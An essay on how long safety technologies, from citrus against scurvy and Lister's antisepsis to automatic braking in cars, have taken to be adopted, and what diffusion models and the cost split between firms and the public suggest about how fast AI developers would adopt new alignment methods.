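# How Long Safety Technologies Take to Be Adopted, and What That Implies for AI Alignment Methods

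## What an adoption lag is and how it is measured

Safety technologies are devices, procedures and tools that make accidents rarer or less harmful, such as seat belts in cars, collision warnings in aircraft and hand washing in hospitals. All of these worked long before most of the people who could have used them did so. The adoption lag is this delay, and in the documented cases it runs from months to more than a century.

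The same delay now matters for artificial intelligence. An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, or to detect when it does not. In one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers the second rates highly. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

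Past cases from other industries can help us estimate how long frontier developers would take to use a sound new alignment method after its publication. But we need to know which delay people measured in each case, because they have used "lag" to mean very different things.

### The field that studies such delays

Diffusion research is the social science of how new practices spread through a population. It grew out of *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, in which the rural sociologists Ryan and Gross investigated why some farmers turned quickly to hybrid seed while others held back for ten years or more. Hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yields better than ordinary seed, but the gain lasts one generation, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. According to DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Pioneer Turns 100* (2026), the first hybrid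 seed sold for $10 or $12 a bushel, when ordinary seed cost 50 cents or nothing.

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers (2003) calls the corn study the most influential in the field and counts more than 5,200 diffusion studies after it. He wrote the book, first published in 1962, to show that researchers working separately in farming, education and other subjects had found much the same patterns. *The Origins and Development of the Diffusion of Innovations Paradigm* (Valente and Rogers, 1995) traces the approach from Iowa State to a circle of Midwestern rural sociologists in the 1950s and 1960s. Rogers also named the attributes that make some innovations spread faster than others, such as their advantage over what they replace.

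Estimates of how long hybrid corn took to be adopted range from seven to about 13 years. Ryan and Gross write that it emerged from the experimental stage in about 1927 and was in practically universal use in Iowa a little over ten years later. Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* gives about 13 years from commercial release to complete adoption in 1942. Rogers, working from the interviews, reports that the average farmer adopted the seed about nine years after first hearing of it. Iowa State College Agricultural Extension Service's *How Farm People Accept New Ideas* (1955) gives seven years for what appears to be the same interval. These last two figures should agree but don't, and both depend on what farmers remembered. Rogers concedes that critics can fault diffusion research for relying on recall. The other estimates differ because they measure from different starting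 points to different end points.

### Two events and the time between them

An adoption lag is the time between a stated starting event and a stated level of use. The starting event might be the technique's invention, the first good evidence that it works, its first sale, or a regulator's announcement. The level of use might be one regular user, half of all firms, or nearly every case in which the technique could prevent harm. A lag figure is nearly meaningless unless both are specified.

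Scurvy, which killed sailors on long voyages, shows how much the choice of start and end dates can change the measured lag. In Rogers's account, taken from a 1981 article by Mosteller, the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice every day to the crew of one of his four ships in 1601. That crew stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died by the halfway point of the voyage. In 1747 James Lind, a naval physician, compared citrus fruit with five other remedies on HMS *Salisbury*, and only the men who ate the fruit recovered within days. The British Navy adopted citrus in 1795, and the Board of Trade did the same for merchant ships in 1865.

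The Navy's decision came 48 years after Lind's trial and 194 years after Lancaster's voyage. The merchant fleet followed 264 years after Lancaster's voyage. The dates are Rogers's and are secondhand, but small corrections to them would not change the lags much. The main dispute is over when the evidence became good enough to act on. Lancaster's result came from a single voyage, so measuring the lag from 1601 assumes that the Admiralty should have believed that result. Even after Lind's trial, other remedies had supporters, Captain Cook's reports from the Pacific did not support citrus, and Lind himself had little influence in naval medicine.

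### Five stages, and how a technique gets stuck

Rogers divides the decision to adopt into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. An earlier version in the 1955 Iowa report ran from awareness through trial to adoption. Both schemes follow one decision-maker. For tracking a safety technique across an industry, it is more useful to follow the technique itself through proof, first regular use, spread to other adopters, coverage of each adopter's whole operation, and faithful use.

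Proof means that someone has shown that the technique works, with evidence that competent outsiders could check. First regular use begins when one adopter uses the technique routinely rather than as an experiment. On a generous reading, lemon juice was proven in 1601, and it then took most of two centuries to reach first regular use.

A technique can fail to spread even when it is simple and some people nearby already use it. Rogers describes a campaign in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of two hundred families, where a health worker spent two years persuading housewives to boil drinking water. She visited every home several times, and 21 of them between 15 and 25 times. Eleven families took up the practice. Fifteen housewives had been boiling water before she came, but by local custom hot water was for the sick, so their example suggested to everyone else that boiling water was for sick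 people.

A list of adopters does not show how coverage grew. The average farmer in the Iowa study first planted about an acre of hybrid seed and took another three or four years to plant all his corn land with it. A survey that recorded only whether he had adopted would have counted him as an adopter from the first acre.

Fidelity, meaning how closely people's use of a practice matches the version shown to work, is harder to observe from outside. In 1954, as a doctoral student, Rogers asked an Iowa farmer about a weed spray. The farmer described at length the unusual ways he used it, and Rogers ticked the box for "adopter". Researchers later called such changes re-invention, and Rogers came to view them favorably because people take up an innovation faster when they can adapt it. Re-invention is more worrying for a safety measure, because an adapted version may spread quickly but may also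 have lost the feature that prevented the harm.

People sometimes give up an innovation after adopting it, which Rogers calls discontinuance. According to the 1955 report, some Iowa farmers dropped hybrid seed after planting strains that did not suit their soil and climate. Governments can also abandon a technology they have required. In 1974 a US federal rule made carmakers fit an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the driver and front passenger had fastened their belts. The public hated it, and Congress reversed the rule after about a year. The stages of adoption can also occur out of order, since a person whose employer orders a change may start using it long before being persuaded.

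### Fitted share and used share

In 1966 Congress required seat belts in all new American cars, but it did not require people to fasten them. Adoption can therefore be measured by the fitted share, which is the proportion of cases in which a safety measure is present, or by the used share, which is the proportion in which it is in use, and the two are easy to confuse. The used share equals the fitted share multiplied by the rate of use where the measure is present. If 80 percent of car seats have belts and a quarter of the people in those seats fasten them, the used share is 20 percent, so reporting 80 percent adoption would overstate the protection by a factor of four.

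Companies show the same gap between buying and using. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) call it the assimilation gap, which they define as the difference over time between cumulative purchases of a technology and its cumulative deployment. They measured it for three kinds of software tool. The gap was moderate for relational databases and for a family of high-level programming languages. It was very large for computer-aided software engineering, tools meant to automate parts of programming, so anyone forecasting from sales would have expected an industry-wide change that was not under way. They advise recording when a firm deploys a technology, as well as or instead of when it acquires it. Swanson quotes them as adding that, in principle, any two events in the process could define such a gap.

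The corn data show something similar. By Rogers's figures, about 40 percent of the farmers in the two Iowa communities had adopted hybrid seed by 1936. But according to DTN/Progressive Farmer, hybrids covered only 6 percent of Iowa's corn acres in 1935, compared with under 1 percent in 1932 and about 99 percent in 1942. The comparison is rough because the two series cover different places and are a year apart, but much of the difference is what one would expect when new adopters begin with an acre.

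### Who does the adopting

The adopter may be a person, a firm, an industry or a regulator, and adoption means something different for each. A driver adopts the seat belt by wearing it, while a carmaker adopts it by installing it in its cars. An industry makes no single decision, so whoever measures the lag has to choose what share of firms must adopt a technology before the industry counts as having adopted it. A regulator adopts a measure by issuing a mandate, a binding legal requirement, which may come before most firms have acted or after nearly all of them have.

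Rogers sorts adoption decisions by who makes them: individuals for themselves, a group by consensus, or a few people with authority for everyone. He finds that authority decisions generally produce the fastest adoption, though people may get round them in practice. Many cases combine these types. By 2002, for example, some 2,400 American municipalities had chosen to pass no-smoking ordinances, which smokers then had to follow.

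Early diffusion studies dealt almost entirely with individuals, mainly farmers and physicians, who made their own choices. Their findings apply less well to a frontier AI developer, where a few managers can order a change but many engineers have to make it work. Because adoption happens at different levels, a single history may contain several lags, one for each level, and the date of a mandate can mark the end of one and the start of another.

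### One history, several lags

An invented case makes the problem concrete. Imagine a sensor that stops a factory press when a hand enters it.

| Year | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | A laboratory shows that the sensor stops a press in time | Proof |
| 1955 | A trial in working factories finds far fewer injuries on presses with the sensor | Proof, under real conditions |
| 1960 | One manufacturer makes the sensor routine in one plant | First regular use |
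| 1970 | Half of all firms with presses own at least one sensor | Spread |
| 1975 | The government requires the sensor on every new press | Mandate |
| 1984 | Nine in ten working presses have the sensor | Coverage |
| 1990 | Inspectors find it switched on and correctly set on nine in ten presses | Faithful use |

There are several correct ways to measure the lag, depending on the question. It is 5 years from the factory trial to the first regular user, and 40 years from the laboratory result to the inspectors' finding. Someone studying the government's role might count the 9 years from the mandate to coverage, and someone studying the market might count the 15 years from the factory trial to the year when half the firms owned a sensor.

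The choice of end date should depend on the purpose. Five years is a fair answer to how soon anybody adopts a proven device. A press operator would want one of the longer figures, because until 1990 having a sensor on the machine did not guarantee that the sensor would work. A company's announcement that it uses a safety method usually corresponds to the row for 1960, or at best to one firm's contribution to the row for 1970. The starting date matters just as much to a forecast. A forecaster who counts from invention in past cases but from proof in the new case will predict too long a wait.

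### What the published averages measure

Economists who study whole countries use the term adoption lag narrowly, to mean the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They inferred the arrival date from the shape of each country's usage curve. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. In their data, the average falls from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 for those from after 2000. Some of that drop probably reflects faster adoption, but a technology invented in 2005 has not yet had time to show a lag of 50 years anywhere.

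Of the five stages, these figures run to about first regular use, and they treat a country as the adopter. Fink and colleagues separately measure how heavily a country uses a technology once it has it, which they call the intensive margin. On this measure, developing economies average 53 percent of the level of advanced ones. The gap can also be measured in years. For example, Vietnam in 1994 had as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1980, a usage lag of 14 years.

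The best-known adoption lag is in medicine, where research is said to take 17 years to reach clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found 23 papers that quantified delays in health research, few of them comparable. Some researchers had measured the time from ethics approval to first publication, others from publication to a clinical guideline or from a drug's synthesis to its approval. Three separate estimates came to 17 years, but they covered different parts of the process, so their agreement doesn't confirm the figure. Only one study used implementation in practice as its end point, and its total was the sum of other researchers' figures for separate steps.

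## Why preventive innovations spread slowly

Americans took up mobile phones and video recorders within a few years, while seat belts and the metric system needed decades. Rogers explains these differences mainly by five attributes of an innovation, as potential adopters see them. Relative advantage is how much better it seems than what it replaces, in money, convenience or prestige. Compatibility is how well it fits their values, experience and needs, and complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use. Trialability is how far they can try it on a small scale first, as Iowa farmers did with an acre of hybrid corn. Observability is how easily other people can see the results. Solar water heaters in California, for example, tend to cluster, with three or four on one block and none on many others.

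In Rogers's account, complexity slows adoption, while relative advantage, compatibility, trialability and observability speed it up. He considers relative advantage and compatibility the most important. Adoption depends on how potential adopters perceive these attributes, so they may rate a measure poorly even when its real benefits are large.

### How prevention scores

A preventive innovation is a new practice that people adopt now to lower the chance of an unwanted event later. In *The diffusion of innovations perspective*, a chapter Cambridge put online in 2010, Rogers gives the examples of a low-salt diet, a burglar alarm and flood insurance, and argues that such behavior is particularly hard to bring about. In *Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS*, Bertrand (2004) also classed measures that stop HIV transmission as preventive innovations.

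Preventive innovations spread slowly mainly because their relative advantage is hard to see. The adopter bears the expense, effort or discomfort immediately, but the benefit comes later and may not come at all. Someone who installs a burglar alarm, for example, might never have been burgled anyway. Even when prevention works, the result is an event that doesn't happen, which nobody can observe. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) identifies the delayed reward as one cause of slow spread.

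Preventive innovations are also harder to try out (trialability), and their results are harder to see (observability). A month on a low-salt diet shows how the food tastes, but not whether the diet will prevent a heart attack in twenty years. Rogers also reports that most people judge an innovation by what others like them say about it, and pay little attention to scientific studies. Farmers who planted hybrid corn could tell their neighbors about the harvest, but people with flood insurance can only report what they paid for it until there is a flood.

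The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. Some preventive innovations spread slowly, but so did many innovations that prevent nothing, such as the metric system and the keyboard that August Dvorak designed in 1932 to be quicker than the standard layout. Almost nobody uses Dvorak's keyboard, though Rogers's account of its superiority relies partly on Dvorak's own work. To show that prevention itself causes the delay, a researcher would have to compare preventive innovations with others of similar cost, complexity and benefit. Explaining adoption by perceived attributes also risks circularity, because people who have already adopted something will probably speak well of it, whatever led them to adopt it. Ratings that researchers collect before people adopt are therefore much better evidence.

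In his 2002 paper on preventing addiction, Rogers proposes five strategies for speeding up the spread of preventive innovations. Campaigners should change how people see the innovation's attributes, above all its relative advantage, and recruit champions to promote it with their personal influence. They should also shift group norms through peer support, place the message in entertainment such as soap operas, and activate the networks through which peers already talk. His older chapter adds that prevention campaigns built on diffusion theory have tended to work better than others. All five strategies act on beliefs and social pressure, and none changes who pays for the measure or who suffers the accident, which matters a good deal when the adopter is a company.

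### Ether and antisepsis

Nineteenth-century surgeons are a useful test case because they adopted anesthesia quickly and another major innovation slowly. On October 16, 1846, the dentist William Morton gave a patient ether at Massachusetts General Hospital while surgeons cut a tumor from the patient's jaw. The surgeon Henry Bigelow published a report four weeks later. A London dentist pulled a tooth under ether on December 19, and the surgeon Robert Liston amputated a thigh under it two days later (Frampton, 2016, *Honour and subsistence*). *Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013) reports that surgeons were using anesthesia in almost all the capitals of Europe by February, and that virtually every hospital in America and Britain had adopted it within seven years.

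Joseph Lister's antiseptic method spread much more slowly. Lister, then a surgeon in Glasgow, had read Louis Pasteur's evidence that microorganisms cause decay and became convinced that they also infect wounds. He used carbolic acid to kill them on hands, instruments and dressings, and published his results in *The Lancet* in 1867. Infection then killed as many as half of patients who had major operations. Yet a surgeon who trained at Massachusetts General Hospital two decades later recalled that hand washing was still perfunctory there and surgeons operated in coats stiff with old blood. Ignaz Semmelweis had met similar resistance over hand washing in Vienna in the 1840s.

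Gawande attributes the difference to two things. Ether dealt with a visible and immediate problem, whereas germs were invisible and infection appeared only well after the operation. Ether also made the surgeon's work easier, because the patient lay still, while carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands. Gawande rejects the more obvious explanations because they apply to both innovations. A lower death rate would attract paying patients just as painless surgery did, and both innovations offended existing beliefs. Both were also awkward in practice. Ether inhalers needed constant tinkering, and a wrong dose of chloroform, which soon replaced ether in Britain, could kill.

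Ether spread unevenly in the United States. The *Transactions of the Philadelphia College of Physicians* (1848) describe enthusiasm in New England and less interest elsewhere. *Ether Anesthesia, Its History and Semi-Centennial Anniversary* records no operation under ether in New York before February 1847, or in Philadelphia before July. In *Discussion on Anæsthesia* (1852), a record of a debate among Philadelphia physicians, one speaker complains that the Pennsylvania Hospital had never allowed anesthetics, even in the most painful operations. His opponent, Dr. Condie, thought that sparing 9,999 patients a short period of suffering did not justify the death of one. American surgeons also chose whom to anesthetize. According to NYU's summary of *A Calculus of Suffering*, Martin Pernick's history of the subject, they believed that women, white people and the upper classes felt pain more keenly,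 and hospital records show that they acted on this belief. Regular use of ether therefore began within months, but widespread use took years.

The larger dispute is over Lister's evidence. In 1870 he reported that 16 of 35 amputation patients had died before he introduced his method and 6 of 40 afterwards. Tröhler (2014), in *Statistics and the British controversy about the effects of Joseph Lister's system*, cites a later reanalysis that found the difference too large to attribute to chance. But Lister was comparing his patients with those of earlier years, and death rates at his hospital, the Glasgow Royal Infirmary, rose and fell with epidemics. For arm amputations the rate was 50 percent in 1862 and 12 percent in 1863. Lister left out 1865, saying the records were imperfect, and the death rate across the whole infirmary that year was 9 percent. *The Lancet* repeatedly proposed that a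 teaching hospital set aside one ward for a direct comparison, but no hospital seems to have done so. Lawson Tait, who relied on cleanliness instead of Lister's precautions, reported 3 deaths in 100 operations to remove ovarian tumors.

Worboys (2013), in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery*, argues that critics had very good reasons to doubt antisepsis, given what surgeons knew then. Many surgeons also adopted only the parts of the method they liked, and Lister kept modifying it. So some of the apparently long lag was reasonable disagreement about an unfinished technique, and good evidence for antisepsis probably came some years after 1867.

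Surgeons in continental Europe accepted Lister's antiseptic method more readily than the British did, though the carbolic acid presumably burned their hands just as much, so burned hands can't fully explain the resistance. Tröhler suggests that German and Swiss surgeons found it easier to work with ideas from the laboratory. Resistance lasted longest in London, where, according to *Lord Lister* (1918), medical students avoided Listerism because they expected hostile examiners to fail them for it.

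Infection was also a visible problem. Brown (2022), in *The 'New World of Surgery'*, describes profound concern among surgeons in the 1860s about deaths from it, and *Making the medical mask* mentions reformers who wanted to replace the large urban hospitals with small, airy ones. But surgeons could not tell whether carbolic acid had made the difference to any given patient. A surgeon who tried ether once knew within minutes whether it worked, but one who tried carbolic acid once learned almost nothing, because more than half of Lister's amputation patients had survived without it and some died with it. Patients could judge anesthetics too. One woman in Edinburgh told a visiting American doctor that the ladies of the city would have chloroform whether their doctors gave it to them or not.

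This narrower version of Gawande's first explanation holds up better against the historians' objections than the original does. It also helps explain why poor statistics slowed the adoption of antisepsis but hardly affected that of ether.

### The adopter's calculation

The surgeon who used carbolic acid hurt his own hands to save somebody else's life. Firms often face the same split, and a simple inequality describes it. Let *c* be the yearly cost of a safety measure, *H* the total harm an accident would do, and Δ*p* the amount by which the measure lowers the yearly probability of the accident. Let *s* be the share of the harm that would fall on the firm itself. A firm that considers only its own expected costs adopts the measure when

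*s* × Δ*p* × *H* > *c*

The remainder, (1 − *s*) × *H*, is external harm, or damage that falls on people other than the party who could have prevented it. For society, the measure is worth buying whenever Δ*p* × *H* exceeds *c*. If *s* is well below 1, many measures will be worth buying for society but not for the firm.

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage, and a firm could lower its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points with a measure that costs $5 million a year. The measure would prevent $10 million a year in expected damage, twice its cost. But if the firm would bear only 10 percent of the damage, it would save $1 million a year, so it declines the measure. It would have to bear more than half of the damage before the measure paid for itself. A firm's share can be as low as 10 percent even where the law holds it fully liable, because a firm with $1 billion in assets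 cannot pay out more than $1 billion.

| Change to the example | Firm's expected gain per year | Firm's cost per year | Does it adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1m | $5m | No |
| Firm bears 60% of the harm | $6m | $5m | Yes |
| Measure lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 100 | $10m | $5m | Yes |
| Measure also saves $4.5m a year in other costs | $1m | $0.5m | Yes |
| Firm bears all the harm, but believes the risk falls by only 1 in 10,000 | $1m | $5m | No |

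For an AI developer deciding whether to use an alignment method, *c* is the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost capability that comes with using it.

The inequality leaves out managers' feelings about a catastrophe. They may dread it more than its expected cost warrants, or care about the people it would hurt, and either would make them willing to pay more. The inequality also leaves out delay, which makes adoption less likely. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a harm twenty years away counts for about 38 percent of its full value today, which quantifies the effect of what Rogers calls delayed reward. A manager who expects to leave in three years may discount the harm much more.

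### Why experience does not correct the mistake

If the firm in the example has misjudged the risk of a rare accident, it probably won't find out. Suppose that an industry has five firms, that each runs a risk of 1 in 500 a year, and that the measure would halve this to 1 in 1,000. Without the measure, the industry can expect one accident a century, and the chance of no accident in a given decade is about 90 percent. If all five firms adopt the measure, that chance is about 95 percent. A decade without an accident is almost as likely either way, so it gives the firms very little evidence about whether the measure works. By then, the firm that declined has saved $50 million, and the manager who argued for the measure looks like an alarmist.

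One accident in the third year would not show whether the measure works either, because an accident can happen that early even when the annual risk is 1 in 500. A statistician would need roughly 65 accidents, from equal numbers of years with and without the measure, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that it halves the risk, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Five firms would take more than 8,000 years to have that many accidents.

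Lister's method was easier to test than one meant to prevent rare disasters. His patients died so often that 75 amputations were enough to rule out chance, and a single ward with a proper comparison group could have settled most of the remaining doubts. An industry with rare disasters has to learn from indirect evidence, such as near misses and smaller failures with the same causes. This works only if firms record these events and share them with competitors, and firms have some reason to keep their near misses to themselves.

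### Preventive measures that spread fast

The inequality implies that a preventive measure should spread quickly if the harm is common and falls on the person deciding, or if the measure benefits its adopter in some other way. Smallpox vaccination fits well. Edward Jenner published his method in 1798, and in 1803 the Spanish crown sent an expedition to carry the vaccine to its American colonies. Smallpox was common and often fatal, so the reduction in risk was large. People were deciding for themselves or their children, and the vaccine was much safer than the older practice of deliberately infecting people with smallpox.

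Ether is a preventive innovation by Rogers's definition, since the surgeon gives it before the pain begins, but it spread quickly. The pain was nearly certain and only minutes away, and without ether the surgeon had to work on a screaming patient. Prevention alone does not seem to slow adoption. The preventive innovations that spread slowly address harm that is unlikely, distant, or borne by somebody else.

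The move from antisepsis to asepsis shows how a preventive practice can spread when it also benefits the people who adopt it. In the 1890s British teaching hospitals began to move to asepsis, in which surgeons keep germs out of the wound with heat-sterilized instruments, gowns and gloves, and so have less need to kill them there with chemicals. *Listerism, its decline and its persistence* proposes that the two main forces behind the change were progress in bacteriology and the toxicity of antiseptics to patients and the surgical team.

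Some cases do not fit the inequality. The British Navy was slow to adopt lemon juice even though scurvy was killing its own sailors, and in the same years it readily accepted new ships and guns. In Los Molinas, the families who refused to boil their water risked catching typhoid themselves. One housewife there asked how microbes could survive in water that would drown a person. Gawande describes a nurse in northern India who had learned to warm newborns by placing them against the mother's skin, which costs nothing and cuts deaths among small or premature babies by a third. When a mother said she was too cold, the nurse wrapped the baby separately. He looked fine to her, and if a baby weakened later, it would happen at home, where she would not see it.

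In these cases the cost was low, and in the first two the decision-makers bore much of the harm themselves. But in all of them, the decision-makers weren't convinced that the measure would make much difference. Adoption depends on the adopter's own estimate of Δ*p*, which may be far below the true figure. Fining the Navy for every sailor who died of scurvy would not have helped much while the Admiralty was unsure that lemons prevented it.

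## Adoption curves and the replacement of old equipment

Once decision-makers accept that a technique works, the pace of adoption depends largely on how quickly potential adopters learn from people who already use it and how quickly old equipment without it wears out. Iowa farmers could switch to hybrid corn at any spring planting, so only learning and caution held them back. Carmakers now fit automatic braking to most new American cars, but because older cars remain in use, it will not reach 95 percent of all cars until the 2040s.

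### Learning from earlier adopters

When adopters learn mainly from each other, a graph of adoption over time looks like a stretched S. It rises slowly while there are few users to learn from, fastest in the middle, and slowly again when only the holdouts remain. The simplest equation for this shape is the logistic curve. If *F* is the share that has adopted and *r* is a growth rate, then

d*F*/d*t* = *r* × *F* × (1 − *F*)

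In the logistic equation d*F*/d*t* = *rF*(1 − *F*), *F* is the share of people who have adopted a technique and can pass it on, and 1 − *F* is the share they have yet to persuade. The solution is *F*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *t*₀ is the time when half have adopted. Going from 10 to 90 percent adoption takes 2 ln 9 / *r*, or about 4.39/*r* years. That is about ten years if *r* is 0.44 per year and twenty if it is 0.22.

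The economist Zvi Griliches, who fitted this curve to the spread of hybrid corn, later wrote that he was not entirely happy with it. In a logistic curve, adoption depends only on time, but during those years hybrid seed was getting cheaper and its yields were rising relative to ordinary corn. In an appendix to his thesis, he tried a model in which the rate of adoption depended directly on profitability.

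The logistic curve also has no beginning, because nobody can learn from earlier adopters when there are none. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, dealt with this in 1969 by adding a second route to adoption:

*f*(*t*) / (1 − *F*(*t*)) = *p* + *q* × *F*(*t*)

Here *f*(*t*) is the rate at which people adopt at time *t*, so the left side is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so now. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the part of that chance that doesn't depend on other users. It covers people who act on advertising, publications or their own judgment. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how much the chance grows as others adopt. Starting from zero users, the solution is

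*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

Values near *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 per year are typical of the consumer products to which researchers have fitted the model. They produce this curve:

| Years after launch | Share that has adopted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 7 | 55% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 15 | 97% |

Growth peaks shortly after the sixth year, and the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes 9.5 years. If *p* is ten times smaller and *q* is unchanged, adoption takes seven years to reach 10 percent instead of a little over two, but the climb from 10 to 90 percent lengthens only to about 11 years. A technique that few people try on their own initiative can therefore look like a failure for most of a decade and still spread at a fairly normal speed afterwards. Both coefficients are probably lower for preventive innovations than for televisions or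 dishwashers, because the results of prevention are harder for others to see.

### Twelve industrial innovations

*Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961), the classic study of adoption by firms, examined how quickly firms in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railroads came to use twelve important innovations, including the diesel locomotive and a high-speed bottle filler. Mansfield recorded when each large firm first used each innovation and fitted logistic curves to the results. The time until half the firms had adopted an innovation ranged from about 1 year to 15 years and averaged just under 8. Half the large coal producers had adopted the continuous mining machine after about 3 years, while it took 15 years for half the makers of pig iron to adopt the by-product coke oven.

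Mansfield then asked whether an innovation's profitability and the size of the investment it required could predict how fast it spread. He measured profitability by dividing the payback period that firms normally demanded by the innovation's payback period, and he measured size as the initial investment's percentage of the firms' assets. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and more slowly when they required a larger investment. With a separate baseline for each industry, these two variables explained nearly all the variation in speed.

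That fit is less impressive than it sounds because it uses six fitted numbers, four baselines and two slopes, for only twelve innovations. All twelve had succeeded, so the results can't show what distinguishes them from innovations that never spread. Mansfield also dated each firm's first use, which may come long before a railroad has replaced all its steam engines. The direction of the two effects is still plausible, and it suggests that firms will be slower to adopt safety measures that mostly protect outsiders, since these have a long payback period for the firm that buys them.

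Copying a competitor's product also takes time and money. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a later study of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitators spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long. For about half the products, the imitator took either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as the original development, often because the innovator had practical know-how that its patents did not reveal.

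### Waiting for old stock to wear out

Stock turnover is the rate at which old equipment, code or models are replaced by new ones. It matters whenever owners cannot cheaply add the device to what they already have. Suppose that from now on every new unit has the device, that no old unit does, and that owners replace a fixed fraction *d* of the stock each year, choosing units at random. A fraction 1 − *d* of the old units survives each year, so after *t* years the fitted share is

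*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *d*)^*t*

If one fifteenth of units are replaced each year, the share with the technology passes half after about 10 years and reaches 95 percent after 43. If replacement runs continuously instead of in yearly steps, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−*t*/15), and 95 percent takes 45 years. Reaching 95 percent takes so long because fewer of each year's replacements remove an old unit as old units become rarer. The fraction replaced each year is probably lower for much program code than for cars, and far higher for frontier AI models.

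Cars don't follow this formula closely, because owners do not scrap them at random. Few people scrap a three-year-old car, and most cars are gone by age thirty. At the opposite extreme, every car would last exactly *L* years, and the fitted share would rise in a straight line, reaching 95 percent after 0.95 × *L* years. The average age in such a fleet, if stable, would be half of *L*, so the two versions can be checked against real cars.

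According to the National Safety Council, the average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, 10.3 percent older than ten years ago, when the average was therefore about 11.6 years. If every vehicle lasted equally long, that earlier average would imply a lifespan of about 23 years, and a feature fitted to all new vehicles would take about 22 years to reach 95 percent of those on the road. If vehicles were replaced at random, with the same average age, it would take about 35 years. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012) calculated that if every new car had forward collision warning from model year 2013, the feature would be available on 95 percent of vehicles in 2034, 21 years later. The fixed-lifespan estimate is much closer to that figure.

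Both versions also assume that everything entering the stock is new. The State of Oregon's (2026) forecast of its vehicle numbers also includes older vehicles registered there for the first time and vehicles registered again after a gap. A place that buys many used cars will get a new device later than one that buys its cars new.

### Projections for American cars

The Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit research body funded by American car insurers, has published projections like this one for more than a decade. They combine the spread of a feature across new models with the retirement of old cars. Researchers record whether each make and model offers a feature as standard, as an option or not at all, and match this with registration data. Buyers decline many options, so the researchers use vehicle records from 13 manufacturers to estimate how often people choose them.

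They then fit an S-shaped curve to past data, using only calendar year and model year as predictors, and apply it to a simulated future fleet. In the Institute's 2024 update, simulated sales of new vehicles grow by 0.7 percent a year. Cars leave the fleet at the average rate for their age over the past 30 years, adjusted slightly each year because cars are lasting longer.

| Feature | First model year | Share of US vehicles, 2023 | Predicted year of 95% | Years from introduction |
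|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 80%* | 2034 | 39 |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | 57% | 2040 | 38 |
| Rear parking sensors | 1995 | 47% | 2043 | 48 |
| Front automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 28% | 2045 | 39 |
| Rear automatic emergency braking | 2013 | 7% | 2050 | 37 |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2004 | 7% | After 2050 | More than 46 |

*Includes vehicles on which the feature was only an option. The Institute had no data on how many buyers chose it.

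Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, and the US government has required it on new light vehicles since September 2011. It is expected to reach 95 percent of vehicles 39 years after its introduction but 23 years after the mandate, which is close to the time that turnover alone would need. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, the feature took 16 years to become available on a quarter of vehicles, and the Institute expected it to take only four more to reach half.

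The spread of front automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the car ahead is too close, is now limited mainly by how fast old vehicles are replaced. By model year 2023, after most carmakers had voluntarily committed to fitting it, they offered it on 88 percent of their model lines and made it standard on 78 percent. Yet the Institute's 2022 update estimated that 18 percent of all registered vehicles had it in 2021, and its 2023 update estimated 23 percent for 2022. The Institute's estimate for 2023 was 28 percent. The 2025 projections, which the National Safety Council republished, put the share at 55 percent by 2029.

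A mandate can remove the delay in fitting a technology to new cars but not the delay in replacing old ones, so it saves the most time when it comes early. In 2012, when forward collision warning was available on only 1 percent of registered vehicles, fitting it to every new car would have brought forward the date of 95 percent availability from 2050 to 2034. By 2015, the Highway Loss Data Institute estimated that a mandate starting in 2016 would save at most six years for the features it studied.

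### Whether lags have shortened

Comin and Hobijn, who calculated the 45-year average cited above for how long technologies take to reach a country, also found that newer technologies have arrived faster than older ones, and that this acceleration runs through all two centuries of their data. Recent technologies haven't existed long enough to show long lags, which accounts for part of any recent drop. That can't explain much of the acceleration among nineteenth-century technologies, because slow countries have had a century or more to adopt them.

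In the United States, safety improvements are spreading through new cars faster, but drivers are keeping their old cars longer. *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that the share of tested vehicles earning a good rating rose by about 2 percentage points a year for a crash test introduced in 1995, and by 6 points a year for one introduced in 2012. But 23 years after the older test began, only 64 percent of vehicles on the road had a good rating in it. Rear automatic braking, which arrived 18 years after electronic stability control, is on course to take 37 years to reach 95 percent of vehicles on the road, compared with 39 years for stability control.

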